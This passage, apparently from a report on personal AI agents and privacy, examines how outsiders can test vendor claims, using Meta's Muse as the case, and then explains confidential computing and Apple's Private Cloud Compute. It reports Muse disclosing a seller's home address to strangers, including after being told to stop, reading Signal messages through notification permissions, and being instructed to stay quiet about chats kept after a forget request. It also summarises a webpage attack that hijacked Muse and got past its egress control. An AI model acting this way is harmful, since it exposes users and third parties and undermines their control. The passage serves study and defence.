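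The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before they see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes the investigation and adds some reporting, says that a digest of the user's memories can appear above the prompt. The digest sometimes includes what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI removes personal information with a model called Privacy Filter, which can miss uncommon identifiers, according to the company's documentation. For example, it might delete a patient's phone number but leave in the name of a small clinic and the date of a job interview.

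According to Constantin, OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after publication. OpenAI's page on consumer data, as it stood in early December, says that authorised staff and service providers may access content to investigate abuse or security incidents, to give support and fix problems, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve models. It does not mention the scale of the review or the memory digests. Few people read a help page before they start typing, and one person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

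Turning off model training should therefore keep a conversation out of this kind of review, though not out of an abuse investigation. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content. Users cannot see the log, so they cannot find out whether anyone has read a particular chat.

Cox's findings concern ordinary chats, but the same training setting covers a dot's actions and the data it fetches from connected apps, so OpenAI's stated policy appears to allow a reviewer to see an email from the patient's mailbox. The help page advises users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". People can follow this advice in a chat, where they choose every word, but an agent finds the referral and the X-ray by searching, without its owner entering them.

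Other vendors use human review too. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does and, in Constantin's account, limits review to users who have switched the relevant setting on and removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users in the product that people review some saved chats. In a statement that predates Muse, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company intentionally limits the personal information contractors see, but that contractors on AI personalisation projects may access some of it. Because Muse is highly personalised, the exception for personalisation projects may be more relevant to it than the general limit.

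Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The absence of usernames only partly answers this complaint. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that an organisation's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data applies even if those recipients cannot identify them.

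### People who never agreed

The patient at least saw a consent screen, but the friend who received the message about injections did not, and the friend's reply is in the same mailbox. If that reply mentions the friend's own panic attacks, the agent may read it during an errand and make a note of it, as Muse does about people in a user's emails. The friend has no account in which to turn off training or delete a memory, and probably doesn't know the agent exists. The patient's settings determine what happens to the words of everyone who has written to that address. Hiding the patient's username from a contractor doesn't protect the friend, whose name may be in the text.

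Privacy groups raised this objection long before personal agents. In 2013, people who did not use Gmail were among those suing Google for scanning emails sent to Gmail users. Google answered that someone who writes to a colleague cannot be surprised if the colleague's assistant opens the letter. Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, replied that people expect a mail carrier to deliver a letter, not read it. It told anyone who cared about their correspondents' privacy to avoid Gmail. Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the case and rejected the claim that emailing a Gmail user amounts to consent to any use of the message, but the case never went to trial.

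Google's comparison fits a personal agent better than it fit advertising. The patient chose the agent, and it answers letters on the patient's behalf, much as a secretary would, so the friend has little reason to object. But the comparison supports only uses that serve the patient. If the vendor trains its next model on the friend's reply, or pays a contractor to read it, the vendor gets most of the benefit.

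OpenAI promises not to sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers, and Meta told Fortune that any misuse of personal information by contractors violates its policies. These commitments concern how carefully the company will treat the friend's words, but they don't settle this part of the objection because they give the friend no choice. A vendor could go further by keeping text from connected mailboxes out of training and routine human review, whatever the account holder's setting.

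### Courts, litigants and police

The law may require a company to hand over data it holds. When a user connects a mailbox to a cloud agent, the agent's vendor can receive a legal demand for the emails, as the mail service already could, because both now hold copies.

A court can order a company to hand over users' conversations even if those users aren't involved in the lawsuit. In the copyright case that led to the legal hold on deleted chats, OpenAI publicly objected that The New York Times was demanding 20 million private ChatGPT conversations, after an earlier demand for 1.4 billion, and argued that most of the users had no connection to the case. Magistrate Judge Wang still ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

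Users learned of this demand because OpenAI had an interest in publicising it. They may not learn of a police request, because American courts can order a company not to tell the customer. The agent's activity record would not show the transfer either.

### Where the vendor's promise ends

A vendor can hold its suppliers to some of its own promises by contract. According to OpenAI's list of suppliers, three of them, including the data-storage company Snowflake, do not process API data when the customer has zero data retention. The contractors who read chats also owe OpenAI a duty of confidentiality. Patients cannot inspect these contracts, but OpenAI can enforce them, and patients can still complain to OpenAI.

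The clinic has no such contract with OpenAI, and the operator of an MCP server that the patient added often has none either. The author of a malicious skill would ignore one. Each recipient keeps the data for as long as its own rules allow, or longer if it is careless. After the patient deletes the conversation and OpenAI erases its copies, the clinic still has the email, and the scheduling service may still have the patient's remark about injections in a log. Someone could break into that service a year later and publish the log even if OpenAI had kept every promise it made.

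## What outside checks can show, with Meta's Muse as the example

Users, journalists and security firms can check a vendor's promises by testing its agent. They cannot see inside the vendor's servers, so they have to rely on what goes into the agent and what comes out. Muse is a good example because so many people have tested it. Between its launch on September 8, 2026 and the end of November, outsiders read its instructions, took it over in a laboratory test and found thousands of shared chats through public records. One user learned by accident that Muse had given his home address to a stranger.

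### Planting facts in a test account

A tester can open a new mailbox and calendar, fill them with invented facts that exist nowhere else, and connect them to the agent. If one of the facts later turns up where it shouldn't be, the tester knows that it leaked. The parrot called Osbert was a planted fact that tested whether anything survived a deletion. A test for disclosure could go like this:

1. Put a different invented detail in each place the agent can read, such as an insurance number in an email and a phone number in a calendar entry. A leaked detail then identifies the place it came from.
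2. Give the agent an errand that needs none of these details, such as moving a dental appointment.
3. Look for the details everywhere the tester controls: the Sent folder, the pretend clinic's mailbox, a booking site built for the test, and a second person's agent account.
4. Repeat with different errands in fresh sessions.
5. Include some errands that do need one of the details. Without this control, an agent that never opened the email would look discreet.

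The details should be long and random. A model can invent a plausible name or bank balance, so a match on one of those might be a coincidence. The chance of guessing a random ten-digit number is one in ten billion.

A tester can also plant an email address that nobody else knows. If a message arrives there, someone has used the data after it left the mailbox. A planted link to a page that records its visitors works similarly, but a visit proves less because mail services often open links automatically to scan them for malware. Neither method detects a company that stores the text, or has staff read it, without writing to the address or following the link.

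### What 60 clean runs prove

Suppose the tester runs 60 errands and no planted detail leaks. If the agent leaks something in a share p of errands, the chance that 60 independent errands all come out clean is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A perfect score in 60 runs therefore allows a true leak rate of up to about 5%. Statisticians calculate this limit with the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For someone who gives the agent 20 errands a week, a 5% rate would mean about one leak a week. The tester would need 300 clean runs to lower the limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. The limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero.

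The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Repeating the dental errand sixty times reveals little about how the agent handles tax returns, and Wajo's test of its own assistant had the same weakness. Attacks are a bigger problem for this method because an attacker looks for an email that works, so the leak rate on ordinary errands reveals almost nothing about how well the agent resists a hostile web page. The trials also have to be repeated whenever the vendor updates the model.

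Proving a leak doesn't require this arithmetic. If one planted insurance number appears in a stranger's inbox, the claim that the agent never discloses such information is false.

### Reading files and watching one's own device

Some agents let users read the files the agents work from. Muse's file browser shows the agent's notes, Meta's instructions to it and logs of its sessions. The instructions are good evidence of what Meta wanted the agent to do, while the logs are better evidence of what it did on a given day. Neither can rule out another copy of the user's data on another machine. The browser also may not cover the user's whole cloud computer, which Sheasha describes as two separate areas, a sealed cell where the agent works with the user's files and a host side with more sensitive data and the security services.

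A reviewer can also watch the traffic that leaves a phone or laptop. The reviewer usually routes it through a proxy, a program that records each connection, and installs a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the contents. Some apps don't connect under this setup, and for those the reviewer sees only the destination, the time and the amount of data.

How much this reveals depends on where the agent runs. With OpenClaw on a laptop, the reviewer can see each request to the model company, including the text of any email in it. Muse's apps connect directly to the user's cloud computer, so a reviewer would see the patient's request go out and the answer come back, but not the search of the mailbox or the calls to the model. Watching the phone is still useful for finding out what the app collects from it.

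After that, the data moves between machines that the vendor controls, without passing through the patient's equipment. Suppose Meta's servers saved an extra copy of the clinic's email to help engineers trace a fault. The phone would still send the same request and receive the same answer. From outside, a service that erased the email within a second would look identical to one that kept it for five years. More testing would not help, because repeated tests can distinguish two possibilities only if they sometimes produce different results.

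### What Meta claimed at launch

Sheasha's description of Muse, which Meta published on launch day, contains five claims that outsiders have since been able to compare with events.

Each user gets a separate virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Many virtual machines can share one physical server, and the software is meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agent's cell inside the user's virtual machine does not contain the user's real credentials. The Indian news site Mathrubhumi reports that the agent handles surrogate tokens, which stand in for the passwords and card details in an encrypted vault.

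All the agent's contact with the outside world passes through a control called Sentinel, which Meta says the agent cannot override. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises a transfer and asks the user if it finds none. Only "limited data" leaves the machine for inference and telemetry. Meta also opened its bug bounty to anyone. The scheme offers up to $300,000 for reporting a security flaw, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

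| Claim | What would count against it | How an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A separate virtual machine for each user | One user's data turns up in another user's agent | Plant facts in one account and look for them in another, or try to break out of a test machine |
| Credentials hidden from the agent | Someone who controls the agent obtains a real password or token | Attack one's own test account |
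| Sentinel checks what leaves | Data leaves with no policy or approval to cover it | Receive the data on a site or in a mailbox the tester controls |
| Limited data for inference and telemetry | Meta's other servers receive or keep more than these purposes need | Hardly at all, except where the agent's files mention a transfer |
| A public bug bounty | Meta ignores valid reports | Compare researchers' accounts with what Meta changed |

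Sheasha also wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and that Meta expected its safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. So one mishandled task does not refute the design. A failure of the barriers around the agent would be stronger evidence against the post's claims, because Meta presented those barriers as holding even when the agent misbehaves.

### What TIME read in Muse's files

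TIME's October analysis relied on the file check. The section on retention covered its main findings: the hourly notes on users and the people around them, and the lessons that go to Meta. Under its instructions, Muse also records how the user met each contact, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. It tries to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud". One example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

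Wired had published a similar finding a few days earlier. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data*, reports that security researchers extracted Muse's instructions on gathering data, one of which seems to have the agent create a page for every person in the user's life. The finding is more convincing because two groups read the files separately and reached much the same conclusion. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's account, and replied that Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share". In the case of the patient's friend, someone else made that choice by connecting a mailbox.

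The analysis qualifies the claim about limited data most. Most readers would take "telemetry" to mean figures such as error counts, not a lesson about when people are easiest to persuade, even one with the name removed. Improving the product is a reason for the transfer, but a user would not have expected the transfer from Sheasha's phrase about inference and telemetry.

The effect on the claim of separate machines is less clear. The instructions have agents on many machines "teach each other through shared lessons", while Meta told TIME that it does not pass the lessons directly from one machine to another. Both can be true if Meta collects the lessons centrally and then changes the product for everyone. Reading files cannot show whether it does, because that happens after a lesson leaves the machine. For the same reason, reading files cannot verify Meta's assurance that it does not share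 Muse data with its advertising system.

According to the files, the original message can stay in the chat after a user tells Muse to forget something, and Muse has instructions not to mention it. This qualifies Meta's promise, repeated in its reply to TIME, that users can always tell Muse to forget specific things. Users could find the message by scrolling up, but they are less likely to think of looking if Muse doesn't mention it.

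A model may follow its instructions loosely or not at all, so reading them is not enough to establish how it behaves. To test these instructions, a user could send the trial mailbox a few emails from an invented cousin who is angry about a borrowed lawnmower, wait a few hours, and look in the file browser for a page about the cousin and the quarrel.

These checks were possible only because Meta did not hide the files. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs wrote that the company wants people to be able to see what Muse writes and to explore "the internals of the system". Meta deserves credit for that, though probably few users know the files exist. Dot users cannot view individual memories, so nobody could check a dot's notes in the same way. Muse may have attracted worse headlines than Dots partly because it is easier to inspect. If a vendor responded by locking the files, it would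 look better without treating the data any differently.

### Shared chats that strangers could open

Users could share a Muse conversation by sending someone a link. In October, the security company Claroc found more than 6,800 of these conversations without receiving any of the links. *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists some of the contents: a loan application, an internal revenue analysis prepared for a managing director, and a holiday schedule with employees' names. The web address of each shared chat included the chat's title, and commercial archives of web addresses had stored the ones people opened.

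According to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026), visitors did not need to sign in to a Meta account. Claroc reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty on October 8 and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Meta had suspended the sharing feature by October 20, and Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) reported that the company was considering changes.

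The accounts differ slightly on what the figure of 6,800 counts. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) says the researchers accessed 6,800 conversations, whereas *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (Radar Digital, 2026) refers to 6,800 conversation addresses. An address in an archive proves that a page once existed and that someone opened it, but not that the page was still accessible in October or that a stranger read it.

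Claroc then rechecked 40 of the 6,800 pages, and all of them returned errors. Meta had switched off the whole feature, which would close every page together, so one would expect 40 errors if the switch worked. If Claroc chose the pages at random, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the share still open at 7.5%, or around 500 pages, but that is much too pessimistic here because the rule does not account for the shutdown.

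Meta does not control the archives, which still hold the addresses. This hardly matters for many chats, but a title such as "dentist fear of injections" would reveal something by itself, and the patient could not delete it.

The exposure contradicts the natural assumption that only people who receive a link will find the page. It does not contradict Meta's claims about separate machines, credentials and Sentinel, since users had chosen to publish these chats and no one broke into anything. It is also evidence that the bug bounty works, because an outsider used it to report a real problem and Meta acted within two weeks. The check did not require a Muse account, and a user could not have noticed the problem from inside the app, where the share button worked as expected.

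### Flaws in the walls around the agent

Meta's own engineers found the most serious known threat to the separation between users, and the public learned of it through a leak. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) draws on internal documents and an anonymous source at Meta. In the weeks before the launch, engineers discovered several flaws in the software that runs the virtual machines. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of their own machine and reach sensitive internal Meta databases. The issue was escalated to Zuckerberg, and teams worked nights and weekends to fix it. The report covers what an attacker could have reached, not any actual theft of data.

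Three Meta executives described the effort in an internal post, which is good evidence that it happened. They gave its start as August 27 and its length as a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched less than two weeks after the effort began, so some of the wider work to strengthen the system probably continued after people had started using it. The anonymous source went further, describing "half-baked protections" and saying that many senior engineers consider a massive data breach inevitable. That is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch is not necessarily unusual. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company is proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

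If the repairs hold, the episode does not contradict the claim that each user has an isolated machine, but it shows that the isolation depends on a large body of software, some of it written outside Meta, in which people keep finding flaws. Meta seems to consider an escape from the virtual machine a serious risk, since its bug bounty pays the highest reward for one. A planted-data test before the launch would almost certainly have missed the flaw, because it leaked no data until someone exploited it.

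Less is known about a vulnerability that an outside researcher reported in September. The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) describes a risk to sensitive personal data and reports that Meta then strengthened its safety protocols and added clearer warnings for users. Warnings are a weaker remedy than fixing the vulnerability because they help only users who read and act on them.

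The most direct test of Meta's design was a laboratory attack, the results of which the security company NebuSec published on November 20. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the researchers stole conversations and took over the cloud machine. Cornelißen's *Meta Muse* (2026) adds that the chat history and saved memories went to an outside server without an approval prompt, and that the researchers could alter both. They eventually reached the store that holds the logins for the user's connected accounts.

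For the version that NebuSec tested, this contradicts two of the launch claims. Sentinel was supposed to stop data from leaving without a policy or the user's consent, and the credentials were supposed to stay out of reach even if an attacker controlled the agent. No prompt appeared, so the user would have seen nothing. The results don't show that the separation between users failed, since the coverage describes the takeover of one machine and not a move from there to another user's. They also partly support Meta's layered design, because the researchers had to combine three weaknesses to get as far as they did. Cornelißen agrees with the underlying idea of assuming an attack and limiting the damage.

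NebuSec says that the attack affected no real users and that Meta closed all the gaps before publication. As of November 22, Meta had not publicly confirmed this. NebuSec is well placed to judge whether the gaps are closed, because it can run its own attack again. But if the attack fails, that shows only that this route is closed, and is little evidence that a different attack would fail.

### The seller's address

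In late September, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) recounts that Muse agreed a deal with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and, when he arrived, sent him a cheerful message saying Robb was there. Robb knew none of this. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Guardian's original report, says the buyer had brought his wife and daughter and waited 20 minutes. The buyer believed throughout that he was writing to Robb.

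Robb had entered the address as the pickup location. When he asked Muse to manage his Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". He still expected to approve each offer before Muse accepted it, but the choice let Muse answer every future message using any information he had supplied, including the address.

While Meta was still investigating, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Singleton wrote publicly that in similar reports the company had found Muse "following direct instructions" and correctly asking for permission. Muse's explanation to Robb was that it had wrongly combined the pickup location with the approval for automatic replies, and had "never asked for consent". A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, since it may just be a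 plausible story. But the two statements are more consistent than they first appear, because the software asked for a general permission without asking about the address.

On that reading, the incident is consistent with the claim about Sentinel, which was designed to let an action through when an existing policy covers it. But the incident makes the claim less reassuring, because one tap on "Allow Always" created a policy broad enough to cover a late-night visit from a stranger. A Gmail token has the same weakness, since it permits sending email in general while the user is thinking of one reply. Meta talked with Robb about what had gone wrong and, by his account, promised to make the choice clearer.

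The disclosure came to light only because a man turned up at a door. Robb then ran something closer to a proper test. He told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to pose as buyers. "And it literally gave my address out to five people," he told the Guardian. Even one disclosure after a clear instruction shows that the instruction was not a reliable control, however many friends tried. Anyone could repeat this test safely with an invented address and a friend's account, and could do so again after Meta's next update.

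### Bank balances that nobody could trace

On November 18, Reuters reported on internal posts by Meta employees whose Muse agents had sent them strange messages. In one, Muse interrupted a conversation about weather and tides with two bank balances. *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026) gives the balances as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, according to 男子ハック's *Meta「Muse」で情報漏洩の懸念* (2026). Muse suggested that another employee contact the seller of a coffee table that had nothing to do with them. Some staff feared that Muse was mixing up different people's conversations.

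If those balances belonged to another user, the claim that each user's data stays on a separate machine is false. The model may instead have made them up, an ordinary hallucination that would not disprove the claim. Reuters could not establish which had happened. Meta attributed most of the suspect messages to model errors, which it said it had dealt with. It also told TechCrunch that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. That may explain why the posts came from staff, but not where the balances came from.

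A model can invent a balance precise to the cent as easily as a round number, so precision doesn't show that a balance is real. Planted details therefore need to be long and random. If a tester had put a unique 20-digit reference in one account and it had appeared in another, the model could not plausibly have made it up.

Such a test would still be unlikely to catch a rare fault. Suppose Muse mixed up accounts in one message out of 100,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300,000 clean messages to rule out a rate that high. Yet if ten million users each received ten messages a day, the fault would occur 1,000 times daily. Users are more likely than a tester to notice faults this rare, provided that they report what they see and someone can compare it with the records. Meta can do this by searching the data of connected accounts for the two balances, but an outsider cannot.

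Another employee's complaint was easier to investigate. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) describes how Muse reminded the employee on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not remember being asked. Reuters then ran tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. InternetUA's *Проблеми з конфіденційністю. ШІ-агент Meta Muse може розкривати приватні дані користувачів* (2026) reports that Muse could read Signal messages on Android through the permission to see notifications, and on Apple computers through accessibility and screen-capture tools. The iPhone blocked the same request.

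Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but the phone has to display the text, and software with permission to read notifications can read it there without breaking the encryption. Meta replied that Muse can access other apps only with permissions the user has explicitly given. The tests do not contradict this, but they also showed that Muse can use permissions from the initial setup more broadly than people expect. None of the five launch claims covers this data flow, which begins on the phone, before the data reaches the user's cloud computer.

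The outside check worked well here. The testers used their own devices, other people can repeat their tests, and comparing systems showed that the operating system can make a difference. Apple announced macOS changes that restrict outside developers' use of the accessibility tools and add separate permissions for AI agents. Google and Meta said they were also working on stronger controls.

State authorities have since taken up the issue of the bank balances. On November 23, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (Singh, 2026) reports that his office has demanded every document on how Meta uses Muse users' data, along with documents on the profiles of people in users' lives and on use by minors. Meta has 30 days to respond. The demand could bring out internal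 records that can't be reached through a test account, including any that show whose balances those were.

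## Proving by hardware that the vendor cannot read the data

Outside tests cannot show whether a vendor's server keeps the clinic's email after answering. Confidential computing can reduce this uncertainty by running the server's software in hardware-protected memory, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The patient's device checks which software the server is running before sending the email, and outsiders can examine that software to see whether it keeps a copy.

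Ordinary encryption is not enough, because the model needs readable text. Homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on text without decrypting it, but Mishra (2026), a product manager at the cloud software company Nutanix, says in the talk *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind* that it is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower. Confidential computing instead allows decryption but tries to control where it happens.

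### From protected memory to a released key

Suppose the clinic's email is on the patient's phone, and the phone needs a large model in the cloud to work out which days the clinic is offering. The exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The server loads the model's software into protected memory, which the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. The server's operating system cannot read it, and the hardware disables the debugging tools an engineer could use to watch the software run.
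2. As the software loads, the hardware measures it. It computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the component changes.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The statement also includes a public key that the software has just created. The matching private key stays in protected memory.
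4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement on a published list of approved software.
5. If it finds a match, the phone encrypts the email with the public key from the statement, so only the measured software can decrypt it. If there is no match, the phone sends nothing.

The signed statement in step 3 is the remote attestation. A common way to compute the measurement is to combine the components one at a time:

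new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. The hardware starts from a fixed value and adds the startup code, the operating system and the program in order. Changing any of them changes the final value, and a program that loads later cannot restore the value that an unmodified startup would have produced.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes another version of the last step. The data stays encrypted in storage, and a separate key service releases the key only to software with the right measurement. This would suit a personal agent, which has to reopen its notes after a restart. But anyone who can edit the key service's rules can grant themselves the key.

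The protection must also cover the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's computation. According to Mishra, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 protect the GPU's memory and its connection to the main processor, but not the fast links between GPUs. This is a significant gap for a model too large for one GPU.

### Why a match needs published code and a public log

A measurement is a string of characters that doesn't show what the software does. If the vendor keeps both the software and the list of approved measurements private, a match proves only that the server is running something the vendor approved, which could be a program that saves every email.

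Someone outside the company therefore has to read the program. Published source code makes that easier, but servers run a compiled version, which may differ from the source if an attacker tampered with the machine that compiled it or the company added something. A reproducible build lets reviewers detect such differences, because anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file, and so the same measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program for protected memory. Without a reproducible build, reviewers can analyse the compiled file directly, but this is slower and makes it easier to miss something.

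Suppose a researcher reads the source code and finds that it deletes each email after answering, and the patient's phone separately confirms that the server's measurement is on the list. If the build is not reproducible and nobody has analysed the compiled file, no one has shown that the researcher and the phone checked the same program.

The list has to be public and permanent, or the vendor could show researchers one version of the software and run another for a single user. An append-only log makes this much riskier, because the vendor can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. The vendor could still approve a malicious release, but the phone would accept it only if it appeared in the log, where researchers could find it.

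### What else the provider has to get right

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also set requirements for the company that supplies the machines. It has to isolate memory in hardware, keep the signing keys secret and restrict what its own staff can do. Those restrictions should also cover the administration tools staff can use to copy or reconfigure a machine. It is hard for outsiders to check whether they do, although the paper cites an outside review that checked this for Amazon's Nitro system.

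A provider can meet all these requirements and still make a mistake, such as leaving a debugging mode on or continuing to release keys to an old version after someone has found a flaw in it.

"Confidential" may also refer to the vendor's secrets rather than the user's. The paper treats protecting the model and protecting the user's data as separate aims, and a system can achieve either without the other. For example, a company could use protected memory to stop a cloud provider from copying its model, while the provider still decrypts the patient's email before passing it into that memory. The email is protected from the provider only if it stays encrypted from the patient's phone to the protected memory.

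### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has published the fullest design of this kind. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced it in June 2024, lists five requirements:

- Stateless computation: PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
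- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits uphold the promises, and outsiders can analyse every component on which they depend.
- No privileged runtime access: staff have no way to bypass the protections, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one person's data without attacking the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can check the guarantees, and can check that Apple's servers run the software they inspected.

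The first three affect the design of the servers, which Apple calls nodes. The nodes have no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging, and they can send out only measurements and log entries of types that Apple has specified in advance. Each node encrypts its data storage with random keys that it discards at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

To achieve non-targetability, the phone sends its request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The phone also encrypts the request so that only some of the nodes can decrypt it. Suppose there were 10,000 nodes and each request were encrypted for 50 of them, chosen without knowledge of the user. An attacker who controlled one node could decrypt at most about 0.5% of requests, and could not choose whose.

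Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says researchers can download the compiled software for each release, check the log and run a slightly modified version of the node software on their own Macs. Apple has published source code for some important parts, including the program that checks attestations and the filter that limits what logs can leave a node. It offers up to $1 million for an attack that runs an intruder's code on PCC with unrestricted permissions, and up to $250,000 for one that reaches users' request data outside the protected system. Users can also view a record, on their own device, of the PCC software that handled their requests.

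Phones may start trusting a release before outsiders have examined it, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after adding its measurement to the log. If a release kept copies of emails, researchers might discover this only after it had handled requests for weeks. The log would still contain a record that Apple had approved it, which gives the company a strong reason not to release such software.

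### What researchers found when they tested PCC

Attested systems still need ordinary testing. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the PCC software on a Mac and a research iPhone to check whether it works as documented. They note that Apple's builds are not reproducible and that Apple has published only part of the source, so outsiders cannot recompile PCC and compare the result with Apple's build.

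The devices used the published protocol. The answers did not depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if the system deleted them. But this is weak evidence of deletion, since a server could keep a copy that the model never uses.

The team found more discrepancies in the tokens that authorise requests. A device holds one long-lived token, which shows that it may use PCC, and a supply of one-time tokens for individual requests. The researchers altered or swapped these and recorded which requests still worked:

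- PCC accepted one-time tokens from one Mac together with the long-lived token from another, although Apple's documentation describes a check that they belong together.
- It accepted the same one-time token between two and five times.
- It accepted a long-lived token whose signature they had overwritten with zeros, although the published source contains a signature check.

They also found that a node has enough information to link requests made with the same long-lived token. An attacker who compromised a node could tell that several requests came from one device, though the token does not reveal the owner's identity.

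None of these flaws let the team read anyone's requests. The first three mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. But the missing signature check shows why reading the source code is not enough, since a reviewer would have concluded from the code that the check was running. Dittmar and colleagues reported the problems to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

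The study also shows that a Mac chooses automatically whether to use PCC, without telling the user, and has no setting to keep AI requests on the device. Summarising an email on request and suggesting a reply both use PCC. The paper states that all of a user's emails go to PCC once the AI features are on, but according to its own list of features, the Mail app produces automatic preview summaries on the device.

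### PCC since June 2026

Those tests ended before PCC's biggest change, its extension to Google's data centres, which Apple announced on June 8, 2026. The extension is for demanding tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same five requirements now apply to Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices reject any PCC software it has not approved. InfoQ (2026) reports that the nodes built on Apple's own chips still run alongside the new ones.

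Apple wrote that the Google version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It promised to publish all the compiled software and to give researchers access to live nodes through its bug bounty. By early October, Apple had published no further post about PCC on its security blog, so it had not announced there that the Google version had the complete set.

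Apple expanded its PCC security guide on July 7, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The new table of contents has no separate entry for Google Cloud, but it lists software for agents. One component, the Multi-Turn Agent, handles conversations and tools with what ConductAtlas recorded as "bounded cross-request state". To move an appointment, an agent has to keep the result of one step for the next. How much protection "stateless" processing gives during such a task therefore depends on how long PCC keeps that working data and which parts of the system can read it.

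### Meta's Private Processing and the version promised for Muse

Meta already runs a comparable system for WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a protected environment where a model can summarise unread messages but neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read them. According to *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay on a private chat feature that relies on the same approach, the system uses NVIDIA hardware and an AMD confidential virtual machine, which runs in protected memory. It also hides who sent each request and publishes a ledger of its software, according to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site on system design.

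Meta's basic design is similar to Apple's, but Meta does not make the chips that sign the attestation statements. Attestation could have correctly identified the pre-launch version without revealing the flaws that Trail of Bits found in it, so the audit was necessary too.

Meta calls the Muse agent's computer "Muse Secure VM", but it is an ordinary virtual machine. It separates users from one another but does not prevent the company that runs the servers from accessing their data. By early December, there was no public sign that Meta had released the confidential version Zuckerberg promised in September.

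The WhatsApp system alone would not be enough for Muse, which keeps files, memories and account credentials for months, while a message summary needs protection for only a few seconds. Meta would have to encrypt these with keys its staff cannot obtain, and run both the main model and the safety models that inspect its text in protected memory. Meta would also have to decide how to handle the lessons that Muse sends back after removing names. Software that sends such lessons could still pass attestation, because attestation identifies the software but does not limit what it sends.

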